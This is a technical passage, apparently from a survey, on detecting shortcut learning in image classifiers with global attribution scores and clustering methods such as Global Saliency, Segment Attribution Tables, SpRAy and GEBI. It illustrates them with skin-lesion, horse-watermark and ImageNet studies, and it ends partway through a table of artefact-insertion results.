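In *NormLime*, Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2019) applied a global LIME score to images. They gave a pixel's score more weight when it made up a larger share of its explanation's total, then averaged over the explanations that used the pixel. Their images were handwritten digits, which are centred and similar in size, so the problem of matching regions across images hardly arose. In a survey, 83 people gave the class maps 57% of their votes, against 26% for ordinary LIME. The votes measured how well people thought the maps distinguished one digit from another, not how faithfully the maps reflected the model.

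### Global Saliency and the ink study

Pfau and colleagues solved the correspondence problem for one artefact at a time by locating it in every image. Their method, Global Saliency, needs a mask, which is a list of the pixels that belong to the artefact. If A is the mask and g(p) is the attribution score of pixel *p*, the score for one image is

m = (1/|A|) · Σ g(p), summed over the pixels in A

The global score is the average of *m* over the dataset. The artefact can be in a different place in each image, since the mask moves with it. Dividing by |A|, the number of pixels in the mask, stops a large artefact from scoring higher just because of its size.

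The average makes sense only if the maps share a scale. Completeness helps by tying each map's total to the model's output. But Pfau and colleagues found that two models with similar confidence could have significantly different attribution scores. They therefore standardised each model's scores separately, using the mean and standard deviation over all pixels.

Their second formula avoids the problem by using only the order of the pixels. If P is the set of highest-scoring pixels in an image, such as the top 2%, the score is the share of them that fall inside the mask:

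n = |P ∩ A| / |P|

An image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 1,000 pixels in its top 2%. If 250 of them lie on the artefact, n is 25%. Multiplying the whole map by ten would not change n. n has to be compared with the artefact's area, because an artefact covering a quarter of the image would get 25% by chance.

Ranking regions within each image works best before averaging across images. Suppose the left half of one image scores 100 and the right half 90, while in each of two other images the left half scores 1 and the right half 5. The left half has the higher average score, 34 against 33.3, although the right half scored higher in two of the three images. Ranking within each image first gives the right half the better average rank. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* compared both orders for regional scores and found averaging first less informative.

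Pfau and colleagues tried Global Saliency on 12,563 photographs of skin lesions. Doctors often mark a biopsy site with ink, so a model might learn to use the ink in its diagnosis. The researchers used a segmentation network to locate the ink and trained a classifier on each of four datasets.

| Training set | Share of images with ink |
|---|---|
| Baseline: the data as collected | From 48% for moles to 76% for actinic keratosis; 58% for melanoma |
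| Unbiased: some images without ink left out | 66% in every class |
| Ink-only: the 8,319 images with ink | 100% |
| Ablated: the same images with everything except the ink blanked out | 100% |

In the baseline model, the ink had a consistently higher score in melanoma images than in most other classes. In the unbiased model, the scores were more even, and their variance between classes fell from 0.007 to 0.003. We would expect such a fall if removing the correlation reduced the bias, but it was not statistically significant (P = 0.33). With seven classes, the test could have detected only a very large change.

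The melanoma result is also hard to explain by the correlation alone, since four of the other classes contained ink more often. Pfau and colleagues considered whether the ink looked different from one diagnosis to another, but ruled this out because the model trained on ink alone reached only 28% accuracy, no better than always guessing the most common class. They suggested that the original model confuses ink with skin pigment, but did not test the idea.

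Other results in the study are stronger evidence that the baseline model used the ink. When the researchers blanked out everything except the ink in the validation images, the baseline model kept its original prediction for 52% of them. The unbiased model changed its prediction to "other" for 79%, a more sensible answer for a picture without a lesion. In a larger version of the dataset, accuracy on most classes fell as the researchers included images with higher ink scores. Accuracy rose for melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis, as expected if the model treated ink as evidence for these two diagnoses.

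The choice of formula affected the findings. The top-percentile formula gave results similar to the mean with Grad-CAM maps, but with a method based on multiplying each pixel by its gradient, the top-percentile formula no longer distinguished the baseline model from the others. Pfau and colleagues could not explain why. An auditor who used only that combination would have missed the difference between the models.

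### Segment Attribution Tables

Hinns and Martens object that a global score of 15 for ink means little unless it is compared with the score for the lesion, or for the same ink in another model. Their Segment Attribution Tables therefore score many named segments at once. A segmentation model finds regions that match a list of names, such as "eyes" and "mane", and the program averages the attribution scores inside each region. It then takes the absolute value of each average and ranks the segments within the image. This means an artefact that strongly lowers the class score can rank high, but the table no longer shows whether a segment raised or lowered the score.

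Not every segment appears in every image, so there are two ways to combine the tables. Relative aggregation averages a segment over only the images that contain it. Absolute aggregation uses all the images, giving a missing segment a score of zero and ranking it one place below the last segment found. The example below has three images and three possible segments.

| | Eyes | Mane | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
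| Image 1 | 0.6 (rank 1) | 0.2 (rank 2) | Missing |
| Image 2 | 0.5 (rank 1) | 0.1 (rank 2) | Missing |
| Image 3 | 0.4 (rank 2) | Missing | 0.9 (rank 1) |
| Relative score | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Absolute score | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Relative rank | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Absolute rank | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The watermark ranks first under relative aggregation but ties for last under absolute aggregation. Relative aggregation is better for finding rare artefacts, but here its result comes from a single image, so the number of images should always appear beside it. Absolute aggregation mixes how much a segment matters with how often the segmentation model finds it. When Hinns and Martens compared six attribution methods on pictures of chihuahuas, the absolute rankings largely agreed. They warn that this agreement can be misleading because all six methods used the same segments.

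In the horse-or-zebra experiment, the watermarks varied in wording and appeared in a random corner, which would have made averaging by position less effective. Hinns and Martens made the tables from a test set in which every zebra had a watermark. The tables revealed the shortcut once 15% of the training zebras had watermarks, before accuracy suffered much. As the share rose beyond 25%, the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the gap in accuracy between test images with and without watermarks grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. A high rank therefore gives early warning of a shortcut but is a poor measure of how badly the model will fail.

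The 15% figure refers to the training data. Every zebra in the test set was watermarked, so the experiment tested whether the tables can detect weak reliance on an artefact that is always present, not how well they detect one that is rare in the images being audited.

Hinns and Martens criticise Global Saliency for requiring the auditor to know the artefact in advance, but their own experiment had the same limitation. They used a list of twelve segments and replaced the least important one, "neck", with "watermark". Without that change, the table would have had no row for the shortcut. The segmentation model can also work without a list, but then an artefact appears in the table only if the model marks it as its own segment. A separate row for all pixels outside the named segments could at least alert the auditor to high scores in an unexpected place.

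Their second experiment used photographs of actions that mostly take place in a typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall or fishing on water. They trained one network on these pictures and another on a mixture that included actions in unusual settings, and compared the two networks' tables for climbing, diving and fishing. The person scored higher in the second network for all three actions, and background segments such as rock and water generally scored lower. Even so, the person came first in only one of the six tables. The second network's training also included random cropping and flipping, so the added pictures may not account for the whole change. The comparison required a less biased model, though not a test set of unusual settings.

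### Comparing evidence inside and outside the object

A simpler division uses only two regions, the object and everything else. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, take the object's location from a box drawn by a person. In the models they studied, an image has 196 tokens, one list of numbers for each patch. They remove one token at a time and record the drop in the probability of the correct class:

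Δₖ = p(all tokens) − p(all tokens except *k*)

Transformers accept a shorter list of tokens, so there is no need to paint over the patch as LIME does. Two ratios then compare the drops outside the box with those inside:

A-TSI = average drop outside / average drop inside

M-TSI = largest drop outside / largest drop inside

A value above 1 means the evidence is stronger outside the box than inside, by that measure. Ten years before A-TSI, *Analyzing Classifiers* used a ratio of the same form, computed from relevance scores.

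The two ratios can differ widely for a small artefact. Suppose a box covers 40 patches, with an average drop of 0.02 and a largest drop of 0.10. A watermark patch outside the box causes a drop of 0.30, and the other 155 patches outside it cause drops of 0.001 each. The average drop outside the box is about 0.003, so A-TSI is 0.15, but M-TSI is 3.

Kang and colleagues applied the measure to the ImageNet validation set, leaving out 11,221 images whose boxes covered nearly the whole picture. They compared three transformers with the same architecture but different training. On images that all three classified correctly, the average M-TSI was 0.64 for a model trained with labels throughout, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. The last two were first trained without labels. Among the images with high scores, the researchers found some in which a watermark was the most influential patch.

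Many high scores had other causes. The classes "ping-pong ball", "puck" and "space bar" had the three highest averages for every model. A ping-pong ball may fill only one patch, so the model has to use the surroundings, and the box around a space bar leaves out the rest of the keyboard. Some boxes were inconsistent, covering a few plants in one picture of a rapeseed field and the whole field in another. A person still has to look at the images to tell a watermark from a badly drawn box. An artefact inside the box can lower the score, because the measure counts it as part of the object.

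Removing one token at a time also has the saturation problem described earlier. The ratio can then become unstable because it divides one small number by another.

Kang and colleagues had no ground truth to check the measure against, so they compared it with a test that added noise to either the object or its surroundings, using 4,375 images. In 60% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and the ratio, the two methods agreed on whether the surroundings mattered more than the object. When the researchers computed the same ratios from Grad-CAM maps, the correlation with the original scores was between −0.01 and 0.33, so the choice of attribution method can change which images an auditor flags.

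## Clustering attribution maps

Clustering sorts the images of a class into groups with similar attribution maps, and a person then looks through each group for what its images have in common. Nobody has to name or outline regions in advance. If a classifier recognises most horses by the animal but some by a watermark, the two kinds of map should fall into different groups, even if nobody suspected the watermark.

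### How SpRAy sorts the maps

The main method of this kind is Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has eight steps.

1. Compute an attribution map for every image of one class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used relevance propagation, but other attribution methods would also work.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small grid by adding up the scores within each cell. They used 20 × 20 cells and got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.
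3. Build a graph by linking each map to its *k* most similar maps, where *k* is roughly the logarithm of the number of images.
4. Write the graph as a matrix called the Laplacian, and compute its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
5. Sort the eigenvalues from small to large and look for a sudden jump, the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups.
6. Assign each map to a group by running an ordinary clustering program on the eigenvectors.
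7. Plot the maps as points on a plane with t-SNE, a program that places similar items close together.
8. Have a person look at the images and maps in each group.

Four maps with 2 × 2 cells can show steps 3 to 6. The scores are on a horse in the upper half of the picture in maps A and B, and on a source tag along the bottom in C and D.

| Map | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
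| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The squared distance *d*² between two maps is the sum of the squared differences between their cells. It is 2 for A and B, 2 for C and D, and 10 for any horse map and any tag map. Lapuschkin and colleagues used yes-or-no links, so with one neighbour each, A is linked to B and C to D. Another option, which Delzer and Bender describe, gives each link a strength with a Gaussian formula:

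s = exp(−d²/2σ²)

With σ = 1, the similarity is 0.368 within each pair and 0.007 between the pairs. The example keeps the weak links between the pairs to show their effect. The Laplacian has each map's total similarity to the others on the diagonal and the negative similarities everywhere else:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.381 | −0.368 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| B | −0.368 | 0.381 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
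| C | −0.007 | −0.007 | 0.381 | −0.368 |
| D | −0.007 | −0.007 | −0.368 | 0.381 |

An eigenvector is a list of numbers *v*, here one per map, that the matrix only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue λ. For a Laplacian,

λ = Σ sᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)² / Σ vᵢ²

where the first sum runs over all pairs of maps. A small eigenvalue therefore means that similar maps have nearly the same number. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) always gives 0. The list (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 0.027, because it separates only maps that are barely similar. Any list that separates A from B or C from D costs much more, and the other two eigenvalues are both 0.749. The jump from 0.027 to 0.749 comes after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two groups, and the signs in the second list show which map belongs to which. With yes-or-no links, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the number of zeros is exactly the number of unconnected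 groups.

The choice of settings can hide this structure. With σ = 3, the eigenvalues are 0, 2.30, 2.94 and 2.94, so the largest jump comes after the first eigenvalue and suggests a single group. Lapuschkin and colleagues also normalised the Laplacian, which makes eigenvalues comparable between classes with different numbers of images.

An eigengap shows only that the maps fall into distinct groups. Horses seen from the front and from the side might also form two groups, so a person has to decide whether a group reflects a shortcut.

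### Source tags and padded skies

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried SpRAy on a Fisher vector model and a neural network, using PASCAL VOC, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. The Fisher vector model's maps for "horse" formed four groups: horses with riders, source tags in portrait pictures, source tags in landscape pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag.

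Researchers had already found the tag by reading maps, so this result confirmed that SpRAy could recover a known shortcut. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate the tag groups, and neither did clustering the neural network's maps. The groups therefore reflected how one model used the pictures. Despite this difference, the two models had similar test scores on horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a model ranks horse pictures above others, was 80.5% and 81.6%.

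A cut-and-paste check confirmed that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the model no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the model detected a horse. Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network.

Both models detected horses more often in pictures with hurdles, so comparing detection rates alone would have suggested that both relied on the hurdles. But the neural network's maps highlighted the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees, while the Fisher vector model's maps highlighted the hurdle. If the maps are faithful, only the Fisher vector model used the hurdle itself.

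The aeroplane shortcut mentioned earlier was a new discovery. The neural network accepts only square pictures, so the software padded the others by repeating their outermost pixels. In a picture of an aeroplane in a clear sky, this adds smooth blue bands, usually at the top and bottom. In one small cluster of maps, the high scores were on these bands.

To test the finding, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the pictures square in five other ways: mirroring the edges, cropping, or padding with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. All five lowered the average "aeroplane" score of the aeroplane pictures, noise the most and sky blue the least. In pictures without aeroplanes, padding with a suitable plain colour raised the score. The effect was larger in about 3,800 landscape pictures, which were padded at the top and bottom, than in about 900 portrait pictures, which were padded at the sides.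 This is consistent with the model having learned to associate aeroplanes with plain sky above and below them. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, so the influence found with SpRAy was secondary and easy to overlook.

### Ranking a thousand classes

A person can inspect every set of eigenvalues for 20 classes, but this is impractical for ImageNet's 1,000. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) therefore added a score for how clearly a class splits into groups. The score compares the distance between cluster centres with the spread inside the clusters, and averages the result over several ways of clustering the same maps. An auditor can start with the highest-scoring classes.

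To check the ranking, the researchers looked for possible shortcuts by hand in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign of a possible shortcut. In the other two sets, the score was hardly better than chance at indicating one, and some of the lowest-scoring classes also had suspicious features. The ranking is therefore useful for deciding which classes to inspect first, but a low score does not show that a class is free of shortcuts.

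The clusters revealed a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, another on pictures of cartons, and mannequin heads in pictures of stoles. Some clusters stood out for other reasons. "Laptop" ranked high because it contained many near-copies of one picture. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters showed ordinary swimming trunks, and the third showed bare male upper bodies, a likely shortcut.

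A real artefact that forms a distinct cluster may still have little influence on the predictions. Anders and colleagues added several artefacts to every validation image. A jigsaw pattern made accuracy collapse, but the garbage-truck watermark had only a slight effect.

In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, the separation score was sometimes too low and sometimes too high. For each digit from 0 to 9, the researchers coloured 20% of its training images and trained a separate model. They then coloured all the validation images to see whether the model would mistake them for that digit. Most models that had learned the colour shortcut got a high separation score. But the score for 8 was near zero even though the model often mistook coloured digits for an 8, and the score for 1 was high even though the model made comparatively few such mistakes.

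### When the artefact moves

SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it has the same problem with moving artefacts as averaging by position. Suppose a watermark scores 3 in one corner cell and a horse scores 3 in a central cell. The squared distance between a watermark map and a horse map is 3² + 3² = 18. The squared distance is also 18 between two watermark maps with the mark in different corners, so one watermark that appears in four corners may form four clusters. This may also explain why the horse tag formed two groups, since fitting portrait and landscape pictures into the same square grid would put the tag in different places.

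A person who recognises the watermark can easily merge four clusters. The greater danger is that each cluster is too small to stand out. If 2% of 1,000 images have the watermark, there are 20 such images, or five per corner. SpRAy links each map to seven others, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7. Only four other maps have the watermark in the same corner, so at least three of a map's seven links must lead out of the group. If all 20 watermarks were in one corner, every link could stay inside the group and the cluster would be much more distinct.

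One solution is to cluster relevance from a hidden layer. In a convolutional network, a watermark activates the same channels wherever it appears. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) adds up the relevance in each channel over all positions to get one number per channel. The maps for the four corners then become nearly identical lists of numbers. The method models the lists from the training data as a set of overlapping clouds of points, and treats the centre of each cloud as a prototype, a typical way of reaching the prediction. It can also flag a new prediction as unusual if its list differs too much from the nearest prototype.

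This kind of clustering can reveal that a model normally recognises a class by a shortcut. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023), the most relevant concept in the prototype for "carton" was a grey watermark of Chinese characters across the picture. An auditor who examined only unusual clusters would have missed it. One unusual cluster contained cartons with cats inside, and the model used the cats as evidence for "carton".

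The best layer depends on the artefact. Anders and colleagues found that a grey border with a watermark on mountain-bike pictures separated best in the pixel maps, while the male upper bodies separated best at an intermediate layer. Summing relevance over positions discards information that may be needed. For example, the blue padding beside an aeroplane could activate the same channels as real sky, which would make the two hard to tell apart. The auditor also has to work out what each channel responds to, usually by looking at the training images that activate it most.

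TF-MoDISco, a genomics method that Shrikumar and other developers of DeepLIFT published in 2018, groups attribution patterns by shape, regardless of position. Neural networks in genomics predict, for example, whether a protein binds to a piece of DNA, and the short pattern that the protein binds to can be anywhere in the sequence. TF-MoDISco first cuts out the short stretches with high attribution scores. It then slides these fragments along one another to find the best match, clusters them by how well they match, and averages the aligned fragments in each cluster. The letters GATA at position 10 of one sequence and position 300 of another can therefore join the same cluster, whereas comparing the full maps position by position would miss the match.

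Aligning pieces of images would be harder than aligning DNA fragments, because a watermark can shift in two directions and also change in size, angle and opacity. A DNA fragment can only shift along a line or appear in reverse on the opposite strand.

### A test with known groups

Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy recovers groups when the correct groups are known. They trained image classifiers on five datasets, each with one feature that should decide the label and one unwanted feature that correlated with the label. Four had two versions with 1,000 images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had the unwanted feature and 98% of the other class lacked it. In the asymmetric version, half of one class had the unwanted feature, but only 2% of the other did. The 2% exceptions formed groups of only ten images. The fifth dataset, 1,507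 microscope images of ovarian follicles, kept its natural bias.

The researchers used relevance from hidden layers and tried many settings. The percentages in the table are the share of images that SpRAy assigned to a small group and that really belonged there. The symmetric versions and the follicle data have two such groups, one in each class.

| Dataset | Feature that should decide | Unwanted feature | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
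|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 100% and 82% | 100% |
| Faces, smiling or not | Mouth | Opacity of a watermark | 20% and 58% | No usable groups |
| Faces, blond or not | Hair colour | Gender | No usable groups | No usable groups |
| Breast cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | Signs of cancer | Colour cast from the hospital | 73% in one class, nothing usable in the other | 82% |
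| Follicles (natural bias) | Layers of cells | Size | 76% and 63% | None |

SpRAy worked reliably only on the synthetic squares. In the symmetric smiling task, ten unsmiling faces had a bold watermark. SpRAy assigned 30 faces to that group, and only six of them belonged there. In the asymmetric tissue data, the small group was mostly right, but the other class was split evenly between the two hospitals, and SpRAy separated its images by hospital with only about 67% accuracy.

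SpRAy might have failed on hair colour because the models in that task relied less on gender than most of the others did on their unwanted features. A weak shortcut cannot explain the asymmetric smiling task, where SpRAy produced no usable groups even though the model relied heavily on the watermark. That model's worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by label and unwanted feature, was 1%.

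Some of the groups may have reflected other biases. In the tissue images, SpRAy picked out a black bar that appeared in only one class. In the hair-colour task, it tended to sort the faces by background colour, which may also have correlated with the label. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the models used these features. The groups might have helped an auditor looking for any shortcut, but they were useless for correcting the bias that the researchers had chosen to study.

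The test was harder than the original horse example, where the tag was either present or absent and appeared in a fifth of the pictures. The watermark in the smiling task was in every picture and varied only in opacity. Ten exceptions may also be too few and too varied to form a cluster. But the researchers knew which feature to look for when they chose the settings, an advantage a real auditor would lack.

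Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers drew the group boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. The choice of layer mattered most. For the squares, an intermediate layer separated bright from dark backgrounds more clearly than a deep one, while the other datasets usually needed one of the deepest layers. Readable maps of the face data often failed to separate the groups, while poor-looking maps of the squares often separated them well. Good separation seemed to depend on whether the maps were alike within a group and different between groups.

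### What wrong groups cost later

Several methods for correcting a biased model need to know which images have the unwanted feature. Delzer and Bender tried four of them, first with the true groups and then with SpRAy's:

- DFR retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- Group DRO gives more weight to groups on which the model does badly.
- P-ClArC removes the direction associated with the unwanted feature from a hidden layer.
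- RR-ClArC retrains the model with a penalty for being sensitive to that direction.

SpRAy's groups were good enough to try with the four methods on five of the nine dataset versions. Averaged over the methods and these five versions, mean accuracy across groups was 2.8 percentage points lower with SpRAy's groups than with the true ones. This average drop is small, but it includes some serious failures. The table shows mean accuracy across groups for the follicles and worst-group accuracy for the asymmetric tissue data.

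| Correction | Follicles, true groups | Follicles, SpRAy groups | Tissue, true groups | Tissue, SpRAy groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 72.5% | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| DFR | 82.7% | 76.1% | 60.5% | 57.5% |
| Group DRO | 79.2% | 73.5% | 75.6% | 38.6% |
| P-ClArC | 76.6% | 78.3% | 65.3% | 32.2% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.8% | 68.8% | 54.9% | 34.7% |

All four methods improved the tissue model's worst-group accuracy when they used the true groups, but three of them lowered it when they used SpRAy's groups. RR-ClArC also made the follicle model worse than it was without correction.

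Wrong labels can lead researchers to choose a worse corrected model. In the symmetric smiling task, RR-ClArC reached a mean group accuracy of 68.7% with the true groups but only 57.0% with SpRAy's. Another candidate model trained with SpRAy's groups would have done about as well as the best model trained with the true groups, but the mislabelled validation images led the researchers to select a worse one.

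Chance, not just SpRAy, strongly affects which model looks best, because each small group has only two validation images. SpRAy's groups for the symmetric squares were almost perfect, yet RR-ClArC's mean group accuracy rose from 79.6% with the true groups to 86.8% with SpRAy's. CFKD had the best results overall and does not need group labels. It trains the model on generated images that change only the unwanted feature, but a person or an unbiased model has to judge those images.

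### An attempt to remove the human reader

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to find shortcuts automatically from a vision transformer's internal connections, without clustering maps. They train a second network to imitate part of the transformer's calculations with only a few of its own units active at once. They treat each unit as a concept, such as "wheel" or "graffiti", and use the learned weights to estimate how strongly one concept feeds into another. They count a concept as a shortcut if it feeds strongly into a class's main concept but is rarely active in pictures of that class, reasoning that a real part of an object should appear in most pictures of it.

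Chen and colleagues demonstrate the rule on two ImageNet classes. It picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", which earlier work had also identified. They also tested whether their connection strengths, weighted by how often concepts are active together, identify concepts the model relies on. For each of 50 classes, they replaced the values of the ten most strongly connected concepts with averages. The accuracy of one model, CLIP, fell from 60% to 22%, while doing the same to random concepts did not lower it. This supports the connection strengths but does not test how often the rule distinguishes a shortcut from a legitimate feature.

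The rule would probably miss common shortcuts. If most pictures of cartons had the same watermark, the watermark would often be active with the class, so the rule would count it as a genuine feature. It could miss the water behind waterbirds for the same reason. Chen and colleagues drew their pictures from three collections to reduce the influence of any one dataset, but this does not help with a correlation that all three share. A person still has to look at the images that activate a concept to work out what it represents.

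## Clustering maps together with images: a skin-lesion study

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) found that neural networks could learn to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in pictures that did not show the lesion. They took 2,594 magnified skin photographs from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) and altered them in three ways, each hiding more of what a dermatologist would look at. They then trained and tested a separate network on each version. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) repeated the experiment after replacing everything outside the lesion with the average training image. The table gives AUROC scores, where guessing gets 50%.

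| Version of the pictures | Original background | Average background |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered lesion | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Lesion blacked out, outline visible | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| Black box over the lesion | 77.1% | 67.0% |
| Black box over about 70% of the picture | 71.1% | 59.8% |

As a check, the researchers trained a network on completely black pictures, and it scored 50%. In an earlier test, 157 dermatologists scored 67% on 100 uncovered ISIC pictures. The dermatologists did not see the same pictures as the networks, so the comparison is loose.

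Part of the 71.1% may have come from the box's position and size, because the researchers centred the box on the lesion and enlarged it when a lesion was too big for the standard size. With the average background, little else differed between pictures, and the network still scored 59.8%. The rest of the 71.1% probably came from the visible margin, but nobody knew which features of the margin indicated the diagnosis.

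The experiment measures what a network can learn from the margin when it cannot see the lesion. An ordinary network can see the lesion and may depend less on the margin. Replacing the background lowered performance by 4.8 points when the lesion was visible and by 11.3 points when the largest box covered it.

### Counting artefacts by hand

Bissoto, Valle and Avila looked for the source by labelling seven kinds of artefact in the 2,594 pictures and in 872 from a teaching atlas: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. Networks could detect each kind easily, even with 90% of the picture covered, but the artefacts correlated only modestly with the diagnosis. The researchers suggested that a network might combine several weak correlations, but thought the source was more likely to be something people cannot see, such as small differences in equipment.

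A group at Gdańsk University of Technology counted artefacts in later ISIC collections. Mikołajczyk-Bareła's doctoral thesis, *Data augmentation and explainability for bias discovery and mitigation in deep learning* (2023), gives this work as an example of how laborious manual inspection is. The first published count, in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros, 2022), covered 1,000 benign and 1,000 malignant pictures. The annotator had worked with the ISIC collection for more than four years. On a small subsample, agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged more than 70%, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, and was highest for rulers. Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski later labelled about 2,000 more pictures and published the combined figures in *Targeted Data Augmentation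 for Improving Model Robustness* (2025).

| Artefact | Of 2,001 benign pictures | Of 2,000 malignant pictures | Malignant share divided by benign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 104 (5.2%) | 521 (26.1%) | 5.0 |
| Hair | 958 (47.9%) | 868 (43.4%) | 0.9 |
| Ruler | 422 (21.1%) | 586 (29.3%) | 1.4 |
| Other, such as ink, gel or patches | 426 (21.3%) | 818 (40.9%) | 1.9 |
| None | 538 (26.9%) | 268 (13.4%) | 0.5 |

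"Frame" includes round and rectangular borders and dark corners. The 2025 paper's text links rulers with benign lesions, but its figures show the opposite.

These counts allow a rough estimate of how much the visible artefacts could explain. If a classifier uses only one yes-or-no feature, and that feature is more common in malignant pictures, its AUROC is

½ + (malignant share − benign share) / 2

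For frames, this gives 0.5 + (0.2605 − 0.0520) / 2 ≈ 60%. Rulers alone give 54% and the "other" group 60%. If the three occurred independently within each class, combining them optimally would give about 69%. Several weak or moderate correlations can therefore together produce a score close to the 71.1% for covered lesions. This does not establish what produced that score, because Bissoto and colleagues used an earlier set of ISIC pictures, in which the correlations were weaker.

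The latest and largest effort, *A Holistic Approach to Multi-Modal Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Buler, Buler and colleagues, 2026), released 57,630 yes-or-no artefact labels for a 2018 ISIC dataset. It too found significant differences between lesion types.

### Joining each map to its image

*Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, published before the Gdańsk counts, started from the covered-lesion result. It introduced Global Explanations for Bias Identification (GEBI), a modified version of SpRAy. SpRAy compares maps by position, so a ruler along the bottom of one image and an unusual part of the lesion at the bottom of another can produce similar maps, even though only the ruler is an artefact. GEBI therefore clusters the maps together with the images.

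1. Choose one class and compute an attribution map for each of its pictures. The researchers used deep Taylor decomposition, and several forms of relevance propagation gave similar results.
2. Enhance the contrast of the pictures and put the pictures and maps on a common scale.
3. Reduce each picture to 10 numbers and each map to 20 with a program called Isomap.
4. Join the two lists into one list of 30 numbers.
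5. Sort the joined lists into groups by spectral clustering. A rule of thumb that looks for the point where extra groups stop helping much suggested four.
6. Have a person look at the groups and name any suspicious feature.
7. Insert that feature into pictures and see whether the predictions change.

Lesion photographs are broadly alike, with a darker patch in the middle of lighter skin, so the researchers wanted to keep the finer differences when reducing the data. They used Isomap because SpRAy's way of shrinking maps can erase small details. Isomap links each item to its most similar neighbours and measures the distance between any two items along the shortest chain of links. It then gives each item a few coordinates that preserve these distances as well as possible.

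When the lists are joined, the squared distances add up:

d² = d²(images) + d²(maps)

Suppose two pictures with rulers differ by 1 in their maps and by 1 in their images, for a total of 2. A ruler picture and a picture with an unusual lesion might also differ by 1 in their maps but by 9 in their images, for a total of 10. Both pairs are equally far apart when only the maps are compared, but the second pair is much farther apart in the joined lists. How much the maps and images each contribute depends on the scale and number of their coordinates. The researchers got their best results with about twice as many coordinates for the maps as for the images.

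The 10 image numbers describe the whole picture, not just the part that the map marks. Pictures can therefore end up in the same group because they look alike, even if the model doesn't use what they have in common.

### What the groups contained

GEBI's first group contained mostly dark lesions with a clear border, and the second contained lesions with a lot of visible texture. Most pictures in the third had black frames. The fourth contained mainly light-coloured lesions, often with a ruler, a single hair or blue markings. The researchers hypothesized from the last two groups that frames and rulers biased the model.

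They also compared different inputs, asking for four groups each time.

| Input | Method of reduction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maps only | Shrinking | Two main groups, and two small ones with 14 and 4 items |
| Images only | Shrinking | One main group, two small ones with 10 items and 1 item, and one empty group |
| Maps only | Isomap | Four groups of similar size, with black frames in all of them |
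| Images only | Isomap | Groups based mostly on colour |
| Maps and images | Isomap | One group with black frames, another with most of the rulers |

In the third row, where the program had only the maps, the framed pictures did not form a group, so the image half of the list must have played a large part in grouping them. A black border also stands out in a picture's colouring. The frame group was a useful hint for a person looking for artefacts, but weak evidence that the model used the frames.

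It is also hard to tell how complete the groups were. The researchers described each group from a display of up to 15 of its pictures, taken in alphabetical order. They did not report what share of all the framed pictures fell into the frame group. Labels like those from the later manual counts would make this easy to check.

Both the manual count and GEBI pointed to frames and rulers. The count also measured how strongly each was associated with malignancy, which GEBI could not do because it examines one class at a time. Hair was the most common artefact in the count but did not form a clear group in GEBI's results. However, the annotators chose their categories from earlier literature, so at best they would have recorded a previously undescribed kind of artefact as "other". GEBI does not require predefined categories, and a person has to examine only a few groups instead of thousands of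 pictures. The Gdańsk group still returned to manual inspection to choose the artefacts for its 2025 paper.

### Inserting frames, rulers and circles

To test the hypothesis, the researchers added artefacts to 884 pictures and compared the model's score for "malignant" before and after. The model was a DenseNet121, a standard convolutional network, with an AUROC of 86.9%. Every picture got the same black frame, while the rulers varied slightly in size, angle and position. For comparison, they also placed red circles at random, because none occur in the ISIC archive. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

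| Added feature | Average change, malignant | Average change, benign | Largest change, malignant | Largest change, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 30.8 | 32.0 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
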